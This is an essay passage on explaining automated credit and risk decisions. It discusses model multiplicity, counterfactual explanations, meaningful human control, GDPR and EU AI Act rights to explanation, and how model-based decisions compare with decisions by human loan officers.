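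In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. Linking a vegan diet to fatigue is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often leaves patients with too much iron, so the link doesn't apply to him. The explanation helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see this. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows which ones to ask. The limit makes it harder for anyone to reconstruct the model or extract private data.

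The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they set different standards. An explanation of the deployed model or a disagreement among good models can be enough to start a review. To overturn the decision, the applicant will often need evidence from outside the model, such as a corrected record or a medical diagnosis.

### Whether anyone understands enough to be responsible

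An overseer may also have to answer for the model's decisions. One standard for this, meaningful human control, came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that each outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

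On one reading, knowledge of the deployed model meets the tracing condition. A pilot has to understand the aircraft she is flying and when to override its autopilot, but not the designs the manufacturer rejected. Similarly, an overseer who knows how the lender's model uses each feature, where it fails and how a refusal affects people can step in when necessary, so it is fair to blame her if she doesn't.

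Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, support part of this reading. They argue that people are directly responsible only for what they know or are in a position to know, so a person who makes the final decision needs an explanation of the system's recommendation. They note that Santoni de Sio and colleagues propose to meet their own conditions without explainability. In Baum and colleagues' example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last. The manager, Herbert, needs to know whether her race or gender influenced this, and he could not learn that from an explanation of some other system.

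But responsibility can also trace back to earlier decisions. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because she chose to drink, even if she could no longer control the car when it happened. Some of the lender's refusals likewise trace back to its choice of one model from several equally accurate ones. If nobody at the lender knew that the other models would have approved some of those applicants, nobody there understood what the choice would do. On Baum and colleagues' account, what a responsible person should be in a position to know can include the alternatives available to her. For someone selecting a model, those are the other good models.

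Under this more demanding reading, somebody in the chain should know that the choice of model decided some cases, and roughly how many, and should accept responsibility for that choice. An explanation of the deployed model does not supply that knowledge. The lender does not have to eliminate multiplicity, because people can take responsibility for a decision they knowingly settle by tossing a coin. Nor does every overseer have to study the rival models. This reading seems better where the choice of model affects many people.

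Even with that knowledge, the person's reasons may not settle the matter. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons do not always favour a single course of action, and that this makes both tracking and tracing harder. This problem with reasons is distinct from multiplicity, which is a problem with data, but the two can occur together. A lender might have to choose between two equally accurate models, one easier to understand and one with a smaller racial gap in approvals, with no decisive reason to prefer either.

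### What European law asks an explanation to cover

European law is mostly concerned with the system that made the decision. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer whom a mobile phone company turned down after an automated credit check. The Court held that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A counterfactual for the deployed model could therefore satisfy the law, even if the counterfactual for an equally good model would have been different.

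For decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 22 of the GDPR includes rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scores. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to contest means little without suitable evidence, and that it should arguably extend to "what if" queries and to information about disagreement among good models. They also cite Recital 71, which says organisations should take measures to minimise the risk of errors. But Article 22 does not mention rival models, recitals do not create duties by themselves, and neither court ruling extended the right as far as they propose.

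The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. After a postponement, this duty applies to credit-scoring systems from 2 December 2027.

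Neither article requires a comparison with other models. However, if an equally accurate model would reverse one decision in ten, a regulator could reasonably count that as a limitation. An overseer who did not know this might trust the output too much, and Article 14 mentions the danger of relying on a system automatically.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

A lender might object that nobody applies such standards to people. Two loan officers can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and she hears only the reasons of the one who handled her file. Huang and Grote report a similar objection from critics of a right to explanation, who think it is a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than institutions normally provide.

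The objection is right that multiplicity does not make automated decisions more arbitrary than human ones. A single deployed model will usually treat applicants with identical records alike, while two officers may reach different decisions about them. An officer can also be mistaken about her own reasons, whereas anyone can check the arithmetic of a readable model.

Other differences justify asking more of the model than of an officer. An officer can consider evidence that nobody planned for, but a model uses only its fixed list of features. A model's quirks also affect far more people. If one officer in 50 distrusts applicants who move money between banks, each of those applicants has a 2% chance of getting that officer, but a model with the same quirk will apply it to all of them.

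The lender can also retrain its model and score the same file again, whereas an officer who has read the file cannot look at it afresh. The lender can therefore measure how much its model's reasons vary, which may take little computation for a small model. Where officers make equally serious decisions, the comparison is a reason to check them more carefully too. The lender could, for example, ask a second officer to review a sample of refusals without seeing the first officer's reasons.
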